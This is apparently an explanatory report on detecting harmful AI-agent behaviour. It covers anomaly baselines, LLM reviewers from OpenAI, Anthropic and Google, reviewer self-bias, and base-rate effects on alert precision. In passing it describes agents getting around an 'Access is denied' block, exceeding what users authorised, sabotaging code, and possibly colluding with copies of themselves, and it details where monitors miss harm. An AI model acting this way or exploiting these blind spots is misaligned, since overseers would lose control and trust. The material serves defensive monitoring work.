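To check a new trace, TraceAegis splits it into units and compares them with the stored ones. A unit that has never appeared before is a structural anomaly. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rules. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace would pass the first check but fail the second.

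Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong logic. As a comparison, they had language models judge the traces without TraceAegis. These are the results for two of the five models:

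| Agent and model | Detection rate, model alone | Detection rate, TraceAegis | Precision, model alone | Precision, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Hospital, Gemma 3 27B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Purchasing, Gemma 3 27B | 34.7% | 71.3% | 98.1% | 76.7% |

TraceAegis raised the detection rate in every case, but its results depend heavily on the model it uses. On the purchasing agent, it found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with either DeepSeek-V3 or Gemma. Of the 150 traces with familiar sequences but wrong logic, it found 130 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma.

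The levels mattered more than the rules about meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels from the DeepSeek-V3 version, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.965 to 0.756. Removing the rules lowered it only to 0.908. Without the levels, the language model had to summarise long, mixed traces, and it merged visits to three departments into one muddled rule.

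The published figures are consistent with a test on about 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces. If so, the DeepSeek-V3 version had a false-alarm rate of about 3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent, and the Gemma version had rates of about 36% and 22%. Precision would be much lower than in this test in an organisation where harmful runs are rare.

In a trial closer to real use, testers at a technology company attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences (94.3%). In one altered sequence, the agent wrote its report before it had finished verifying its findings. Liu and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for this trial, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the system would have flagged.

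All three agents follow nearly fixed workflows, so an unfamiliar sequence is a strong sign of trouble. The operations agent's work varies far more, so three months of history would contain only a small share of its harmless sequences, and TraceAegis would flag many of the rest. The researchers generated the traces for the two main tests themselves, and real requests are probably messier. TraceAegis can learn new relations between tools from new traces, but it never removes old ones, so if a harmful run gets into the learning data, the team has to remove that run and rebuild the model.

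### Does unusual mean harmful?

The best-known criticism of anomaly detection is *Outside the Closed World* (2010), in which Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations so rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, despite years of research and good published results. Part of their answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, while anomaly detection requires recognising things that don't. Training a system only on normal activity means assuming that the examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title. Sommer and Paxson argued that network traffic is far too varied for this assumption to hold.

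They also described a "semantic gap". Even when a system correctly flags something as unusual, an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. Errors also do more harm than in other uses of machine learning. A bookshop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but every false alert uses up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. Finally, researchers had few realistic public datasets, so good test results were weak evidence of how a system would perform in a real network.

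AI agents widen the semantic gap because much of the harm they do looks ordinary. If an operations agent deletes a live server by mistake, for instance, that deletion may differ from its routine ones only in the server's name. An agent that finds a new way to fix the checkout, on the other hand, may get a very high anomaly score even though its work is good.

One improvement is to train detectors on harmful examples as well as normal ones. *TrajAD* (2026) alters correct agent runs and completes them to produce realistic bad ones, then trains a model on both kinds. The resulting detector did better than general-purpose language models, which struggled to tell the two apart. But the researchers still had to think of the failures they generated, so this method brings back some of the weakness of rules.

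Embeddings and language models have also narrowed the semantic gap, since they can compare what calls were about as well as how large they were. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still treats the closed-world assumption as the central weakness of anomaly detection, and therefore argues for detectors that can reason about what they find.

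Evaluation has improved less. Zavrak notes that an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of harmless data. TraceAegis's success on fixed workflows fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to target a narrow, well-understood activity and a specific threat. There is much less evidence that anomaly detection works for general-purpose agents, which tend to have the broadest privileges.

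### What unsettles an agent's baseline

A new kind of task is the most common disturbance to a baseline. In Zavrak's experiment, a detector that used only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks. The same method fell to 0.640 on tasks absent from the training sessions, because it had mostly learned which tools went with which task. The detector that used content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. A shop that tests its baseline on last month's tickets and then has the agent process refunds for the first time should expect a similar drop.

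Changes to the model or its instructions can shift all of an agent's behaviour at once. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour may change after an update even if its public name stays the same. The shop might learn about such an update only from a sudden rise in alerts. Detectors trained on the old behaviour can also perform worse, according to *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems. It addresses this by generating new labelled traces whenever the models or components change, so that developers can retest their detectors. The shop could similarly run a set of typical tickets through each new version in a test environment and fit a provisional baseline before release.

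Agents that exist for a single job have no history. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it, and then it can't choose the right baseline.

Behaviour can also drift slowly without an update. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) attributes this to the agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings, citing the example of an agent that learns to handle complaints with more empathy and gradually departs from company policy. Slow drift is a problem for baselines that update themselves. Suppose the operations agent's average rises by 5% a week from 40 reads an hour. It reaches 65 after ten weeks, but never rises by more than about 3 reads in a week,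 which is less than a third of a standard deviation. A baseline fitted only to the previous week would never show a large change. If the shop had kept the original baseline, it would see the average pass the limit of 70 in the twelfth week.

A fixed baseline, by contrast, becomes outdated as the business grows. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research in which adaptive baselines detected drift faster than static thresholds for four kinds of anomaly, including a change of goal and a sudden rise in cost. It is therefore sensible to keep both kinds of baseline and to have a person approve any change to the fixed one. In *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), which deals with agents in phone networks, the monitor also waits until a deviation has lasted for a set period before it raises an alarm. This avoids alerts about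 brief fluctuations but delays detection. The paper leaves the length of the period and the threshold to a later study.

The hardest problem to notice is harm that was already happening when the team learned the baseline. If the slow theft had been running for the whole three months, the shop would have found a mean of 65 reads an hour and set its limit at 95. The theft would then score zero, and a drop back to 40 reads an hour would score −2.5. To reduce this risk, the team can search the learning period with rules and tripwires before fitting the baseline, and compare the result with runs from a test environment that holds no real customer data. Even one innocent extreme, such as a monthly job of 200 reads, would raise the limit from 70 to about 75 in a month of hourly data. The median and similar measures are less sensitive to such extremes than the mean.

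### What security teams report

In November 2026 Help Net Security reported a survey that asked security professionals how well their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at this, and about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. Only about a tenth fell in between, which is odd for a question about skill. Respondents may have had very different agents in mind, since a program that files the same report every night is much easier to model than an agent like the shop's.

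About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for agents, while 76.2% kept them for user sign-ins. Non-human identities also include service accounts with predictable routines, such as running a backup at the same time every night, and these may explain much of the confidence.

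Just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours after detecting a behavioural anomaly to complete the investigation and repair. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, not only those caused by agents. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines, which is broadly consistent with Sommer and Paxson's work.

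The survey warrants some caution because the article gives no sample size and the answers are opinions rather than measured detection rates. Abnormal AI, the company behind the survey, also benefits commercially if readers conclude that they need better baselines. It describes itself as "the leader in behavioral AI security" and has announced a behavioural model for cybersecurity called Attune 1.0. However, that commercial interest does not explain why two in five respondents were so satisfied.

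### Narrower baselines and the declared task

One remedy is to give each kind of task its own baseline. Suppose the operations agent spends half its hours on performance tickets, with a mean of 32 reads, and half on data-repair tickets, with a mean of 48, and each group has a standard deviation of 6. Together they produce the same mean of 40 and standard deviation of 10 as before. The theft at 65 reads now scores 5.5 in an hour of performance work, which raises an alert, but only 2.8 in an hour of data repair, which does not. The monthly job would look normal compared with earlier monthly jobs.

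*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends baselines of this kind, fitted separately to each class of scenario. It also suggests running the same scenario many times to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong. This is practical for agents because, unlike employees, they can repeat a task fifty times in an afternoon. Narrow baselines each have less data behind them, however. The monthly job, for example, runs only twelve times a year. The task label must come from the ticket system rather than the agent.

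Short-lived copies of an agent can share one baseline for their type. This approach goes back to Denning, whose profiles could cover a class of users as well as an individual. A model update changes all the copies at once, so they can still be usefully compared with each other, but not with last month's behaviour. But if the update itself is harmful, or every copy reads the same poisoned document, the copies will all look normal next to each other.

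The most direct remedy is to compare behaviour with the assigned task instead of with past behaviour. *MCPShield* (2026) does this for the tool servers that agents connect to. It compares a server's recent and earlier behaviour, but does not treat a change alone as malicious. A language model gives a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

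*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift as beginning at the first step after which an agent's run no longer matches any run that would be faithful to the task. For the slow checkout, faithful runs might fix a query or enlarge a server, so either would be acceptable even if the agent had never done it before. Uploading the customer list would not match any faithful run, however often the agent had uploaded files in the past. The definition also covers an agent that drifts, returns to useful work for a few steps and drifts again, which a monitor that looks only at the latest calls could miss.

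By this standard the theft at 65 reads an hour would be wrong and the monthly job would be right, which an analyst could not tell from the z-score. But nobody can write out every acceptable way to fix a slow checkout, so someone has to read the ticket and judge whether the steps make sense for it. An analyst can do that for a few runs a day, but the shop would need software that can read both the ticket and the trace to do it for thousands.

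## Language models that review suspicious agent activity

A second language model can do this reading. The security team gives it the ticket, the agent's trace and a written policy, and asks whether the agent's actions fit the task, which can't be judged from counts or rules alone. If the operations agent switches off the fraud check to speed up the checkout, the reviewing model can infer that the engineer wanted a faster page and did not ask for weaker protection against fraud.

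The reviewer can give its reasons in plain language, which saves an analyst some time. But each review costs money and takes a few seconds, and the reviewer makes mistakes. A security team therefore has to decide which actions to send for review, and when.

### Before the action or after it

When the review happens before the action, the software around the agent holds the tool call and runs it only if the reviewer approves. This makes the reviewer a preventive control, so a deletion it blocks leaves the server intact. However, if each check takes three seconds, a run with 100 tool calls finishes five minutes later. False alarms also interrupt legitimate work immediately, and people tend to switch off a safeguard that is slow or noisy. OpenAI gives this as a reason for accepting a code reviewer that finds slightly fewer problems but raises fewer false alarms.

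Reviewing an action after it happens adds no delay and gives the reviewer more evidence. If the operations agent reads 40,000 customer records, the read alone is ambiguous, but it becomes much less so when the agent uploads them to an unknown recipient six minutes later. However, the review can only report what happened, and by then the records have already left the company.

A common compromise is to hold only the riskier actions for review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex needs something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewing agent can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within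 the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer does not widen the agent's permissions, since it decides only on requests that already needed approval. This kind of review works best when the sandbox allows the agent to do little without approval. As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, the reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. The shop's operations agent is already allowed to change servers and settings without asking, so a reviewer that saw only requests for further access would miss most of the harm the agent could do.

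### Using rules to choose what the model reads

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a way to hold risky actions without depending on a sandbox. Rules that take little compute check every action before the agent takes it and pass some of them to a reviewing model. A rule may apply to a single action, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern, or to a sequence of actions, as the shop's upload rule does.

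The reviewer receives the task, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rules that fired. It labels the pending action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its label. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action, shuts down the agent and saves the reviewer's explanation as an incident report.

The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They began with one broad rule, which sent the reviewer every action that could change something or send information out, and a general instruction for the reviewer. Another language model then studied the missed and falsely flagged runs and proposed better rules and instructions. The system kept a proposal only if it raised this score:

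J = TPR − FPR − λ × C/C₀

TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false-alarm rate, C is the average number of tokens used to review a run, and C₀ is that number before tuning. Tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers charge for a model. The weight λ sets how much token use matters, and the researchers chose 0.1. Before tuning, the system detected 47.5% of harmful training runs and flagged 5% of harmless ones, so J was 0.475 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, it detected 95% and flagged 7.5%, and token use had fallen to 46% of its starting value, so J was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829.

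With this weight, halving the original cost is worth as much as detecting another 5% of harmful runs. The score also gives one percentage point of false alarms the same weight as one point of missed harm. An organisation with few harmful runs would probably want to penalise false alarms more heavily, because they can easily outnumber the real alerts.

### What the test found

The researchers used OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks in which agents use a shell, files, a browser and a chat tool. Some simulated colleagues in the chat press the agent to do something unsafe. The final test covered 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, on tasks that had played no part in the tuning:

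| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules and instructions before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules and instructions after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system cost 69% less than reviewing every action. It detected 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66 under full review, and raised four false alarms rather than eight. The untuned version did much worse even though it reviewed most of the actions, so much of the improvement probably came from better instructions for the reviewer.

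Reviewing everything caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules never sent the reviewer the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by number, without the button's text, so no rule could have recognised them. Better telemetry might have helped in those two cases. In the other five runs, the reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

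The false-alarm rate of 5.9% is uncertain. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of safe runs, although this set should have been easier because 32 of its 51 tasks also appeared in the training data. Zhang, Yang and Xu attribute the higher rate to some harmless runs that were repeatedly judged suspicious. Both sets are small (8 false alarms in 33 safe runs for the validation set, and 4 in 68 for the set behind the 5.9% figure), and their combined rate is about 12%.

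Safety-filter rejections also affect the results. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's filter sometimes rejected a request because the trace contained harmful material. The researchers counted each rejection as a flag. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 relied on a rejection alone, and without them the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. The true figure is unknown because reviewing stopped at the rejection. Blocking an action that nobody could review is a sensible policy, and only one of the 15 rejections occurred in a safe run. But a rejection gives the analyst no explanation, and a shop whose customers send angry or threatening complaints might see more rejections in harmless runs.

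The benchmark used recorded runs from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so no agent could respond to a block, and today's agents may fail in other ways. The researchers kept only runs that two separate checks had labelled the same way, which leaves out many borderline cases. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with the logs, which is a strong assumption for an agent with broad privileges unless the organisation has put the logs out of its reach.

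In two further tests, the researchers ran their own simulated groups of agents. The tuned system stopped all ten attacks in each test and raised no false alarms, while using over 80% fewer tokens than reviewing every action. Each test had only ten harmless runs, though, and a system that wrongly flags 20% of harmless runs would still have about one chance in nine of flagging none of the ten. The researchers suggest that later tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are a large part of the operations agent's work.

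### Judging what the user authorised

Anthropic has published accuracy figures for a reviewer in everyday use. In the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, a model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless kinds of action, such as reading a file, skip the review. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on the rest, and the model reasons at length only about actions the filter would block.

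| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% rate is per action, so if errors were independent, a run of 100 tool calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent why an action was refused, so that it can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

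In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly thought the user had approved it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an engineer at the shop who writes "sort out the checkout problem" has not said whether the agent may restart the payment server. A better model could not work out what the engineer had decided about the restart, because the engineer never made that decision.

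Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Hidden instructions in a document can also mislead a reviewer that reads it, so any reviewer needs protection against them. However, the restricted view also keeps the reviewer from telling whether the agent found a server name in a database or guessed it before using it in a command.

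Other measurements vary widely. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Claude Code's reviewing system missed 81.0% of excessive actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. Some of the excessive actions never reached the reviewer, but it missed about 70% of those that did. This is a second-hand summary, and the test varied how clear the requests were and how much damage the actions could do, so its results do not give a miss rate for ordinary work. They suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how clearly people state what they want.

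People may not do better than a model when they have to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the model blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer at the shop would, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the operations agent makes many such changes.

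### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's reviewer, Agent Anomaly Detection, checks an agent's actions after they happen. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that it was in private preview, a trial for selected customers. A separate service, Agent Platform Threat Detection, looks for threats such as known malicious programs.

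Google Cloud's new anomaly detection service for agents runs a quick statistical pass over all traffic to pick out unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in depth. The *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also describes a closer analysis of individual tool calls and their arguments. Each finding includes a severity, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. The service runs outside the agent's own workflow, so it does not slow the agent down.

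Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The pattern is unusual, though it may involve no error or explicit breach of policy. The user could be a patient customer or someone copying the catalogue, and telling which requires reading the conversation.

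The statistical first pass saves money but limits what the model can find. If the operations agent switches off the fraud check in an otherwise ordinary session, the first pass may not flag it, and the model will never review the session. A team using this kind of system could also send the model a small random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how much harm the first pass misses.

The service also requires customers to record prompts and outputs, which creates a privacy risk. It covers only agents built with Google's own development kit whose logs are stored in the United States, and customers must enable it for each agent. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and check those detectors' accuracy on past traffic, which would at least let each customer measure the service on its own agents.

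### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has released details of how it monitors its internal coding agents, which can reach some company systems and read the code behind certain safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each conversation after it ends, including the tool calls and the agent's written reasoning. The system finishes within 30 minutes, assigns a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to staff. Staff see only the conversations it flags, which limits the loss of privacy.

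By March 2026, OpenAI had run the system for five months and covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently against its users. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. That could still be many runs, since 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000.

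The 30 minutes begin when the conversation ends, so an early harmful action in a four-hour session could go unreviewed for more than four hours. A review that late is too slow to stop a theft, but it can still help prevent the next one. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

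OpenAI also reports that the system flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others that they had not. This shows that the system catches the kind of incident people notice, but it does not establish the detection rate, because obvious incidents are easier for both people and models to spot. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful runs are obvious and 80 are subtle. If employees report 10 of the obvious runs, and the system flags all 20 obvious runs and 8 subtle ones, it has flagged every run that employees reported but only 28% of the harmful runs.

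IT Brief UK notes that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in ordinary traffic. To measure this, a team has to plant runs it knows are harmful, including subtle ones, and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score in one such test, where an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

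### Should a model judge its own kind?

The reviewer in these systems may be the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. If the agent doesn't recognize that a command is dangerous, the reviewer may not either. A more worrying possibility is that a model with hidden aims would choose not to report a copy of itself. OpenAI's monitoring has found no sign of such aims so far, but that would be poor evidence of their absence if the reviewer had them too.

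There is better evidence for the simpler problem of models favouring their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of the same action in different settings. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed hidden malicious instructions. In another, models' AUROC for separating working code from faulty code fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to between 0.89 and 0.92 when they judged code they had just written.

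Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation, so a team can avoid most of it by giving the reviewer the task and the trace in a fresh conversation. Asking the agent "was that safe?" at the end of its run is cheaper but less reliable. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias often disappeared when models judged someone else's work, so a test on another model's recorded runs can overstate how well self-review works. Their experiments used short, simple tasks, and the effect on long runs is unknown.

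A fresh conversation may not remove all of a reviewing model's preferences. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored how well customer-service agents handled complaints, and each favoured agents from its own model family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. Such results do not necessarily show bias, because the judge's own family may have given better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating these two explanations. Scoring the quality of an answer is also a different task from spotting a harmful action.

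The usual reply to the objection is to have several different models, including older ones, review each run. A newer model is likely to understand complicated actions better, while an older or unrelated one may notice something the newer one overlooks. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful runs and either can raise an alert. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they make the same mistakes, in which case the second reviewer adds cost without catching any more harmful runs. A second reviewer may also add false alarms, since two independent reviewers that each flag 5% of harmless runs would together flag nearly 10%.

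Real models probably fall between these extremes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how far language models' mistakes overlap and found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. It also found that model judges favour models similar to themselves. The fact that a reviewer comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it will make different mistakes. The shop could test this by giving both reviewers the same planted harmful runs. If the second catches few of those that the first misses, the shop would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as having an engineer approve any change the agent makes to the payment settings before it takes effect.

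## Why most alerts are false when harmful actions are rare

A monitor's false-alarm rate applies to every harmless run, and nearly all runs are harmless. Even a fairly accurate monitor, with a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, can therefore raise hundreds of false alerts for each real one. Stefan Axelsson, then a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and extended it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

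Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 healthy people. The base rate is how common the condition is, and ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy.

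Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that never misses an intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 would raise about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits how well a detector performs. In published test results, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times his target of one in 100,000, though some detectors that matched known patterns came close to the target.

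### The calculation for agent runs

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of runs that are harmful, and let TPR and FPR be the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Out of N runs, pN are harmful, and the monitor flags p × TPR × N of them. It also flags (1 − p) × FPR × N harmless runs. Precision is the share of all these alerts that are about something harmful:

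precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the online shop grows until its agents complete 100,000 runs a month, 10 of them harmful. The shop uses a monitor as accurate as the one Zhang, Yang and Xu tested, which detected 72.8% of harmful runs and flagged 5.9% of harmless ones. The monitor catches about 7 of the 10 harmful runs and raises about 5,900 false alarms, so only about one alert in 810 is real, a precision of 0.12%. The table repeats the calculation for higher base rates. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the alerts would be real.

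| Base rate | Harmful runs | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 728 | 5,841 | 11% | 0.74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 73 | 5,894 | 1.2% | 0.073% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 5,899 | 0.12% | 0.007% |

Catching more of the harmful runs would hardly raise precision. At the lowest base rate, a monitor that caught all 10 would still have a precision of 0.17%. For half of its alerts to be real, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 800.

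The alerts still carry information. A flagged run is about 12 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random, and an unflagged run has about a 1 in 35,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all runs. But because harmful runs are so rare, even a flagged run has only about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

The base rate and the false alarm rate are both uncertain. The base rates in the table are assumptions, and Axelsson also called his own figures subjective. The 5.9% false alarm rate comes from 4 false alarms in 68 harmless runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 14.4%. With 10 harmful runs in 100,000, that interval corresponds to between 1,600 and 14,400 false alarms, and a precision between 0.45% and 0.05%. Even at the lowest false alarm rate in that interval, there would be more than 200 false alerts for each real one.

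Much lower false-alarm rates seem possible. OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs, so its false-alarm rate for these alerts was no more than about 0.01%, close to what the shop would need. But OpenAI does not know how much harm the monitor misses, and a monitor can reach a low false-alarm rate by flagging very little.

### From alerts to working hours

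The time an analyst needs for an alert varies a great deal. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, know of no accepted model for estimating it, so the 10 minutes used here is an assumption. At that pace, the 5,906 alerts in the lowest row of the table take 984 hours a month, or 135 hours for each harmful run found. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the total is similar (1,095 hours), but it comes to only an hour and a half for each harmful run found. The total workload depends almost entirely on the number of harmless runs. At 3 minutes per alert, the alerts in the lowest row would still take 295 hours a month.

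An analyst who can spend 150 hours a month on alerts gets through 900 of them, about 15%. If she chose them at random, she would find, on average, one of the seven harmful runs that the monitor flagged. The shop would therefore catch about 11% of all harmful runs, even though the monitor flags 72.8% of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes tracking the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. For this shop it would be 85%.

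### What happens in security operations centres

The best measurements come from ordinary network monitoring rather than the monitoring of agents. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois with a nine-person security team. Between 2018 and 2022, its monitoring tool raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. The researchers looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months:

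| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had ordered. Even the 0.01% overstates how often alerts led to a new attack, because 1,101 of the 1,114 came from a single break-in. On the day somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, one of the 24,921 alerts was about it.

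Despite the many alerts, the centre's network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The analysts did not have to read every alert, because a router automatically blocked the source of many failed attempts. Yang and colleagues warn that they studied only one site, with an unusually open network, and had no alerts from individual machines.

Analysts' own accounts fit these figures. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The sample was small, and it was not random because senior staff helped to recruit participants. The interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct but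 useless alerts. Analysts in an earlier interview study may not have counted such alerts as false, which could explain why they did not consider false positives a serious problem.

Benign triggers will probably be common with AI agents too. For example, the shop's upload rule flags records sent to a newly hired email provider. A more accurate detector of bulk uploads would raise the same alert. To avoid it, the monitor would need information about the provider's contract.

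Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alerts as tedious work that can burn analysts out and eventually make them less responsive. They cite the 2013 theft of credit card data from Target, the US retailer. A new detection tool raised an alarm and analysts in Bangalore passed it on, but the team in Minneapolis did nothing. Distrust of the tool may have played a part, but one case can't show how often analysts ignore real alerts.

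In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on alert fatigue among security staff and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reported that people are worse at monitoring when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent, but that few quantitative experiments on security analysts had been published. The precision at which analysts stop taking alerts seriously is therefore unknown, although 0.12% is far below the 50% suggested by the older studies.

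### Raising the threshold

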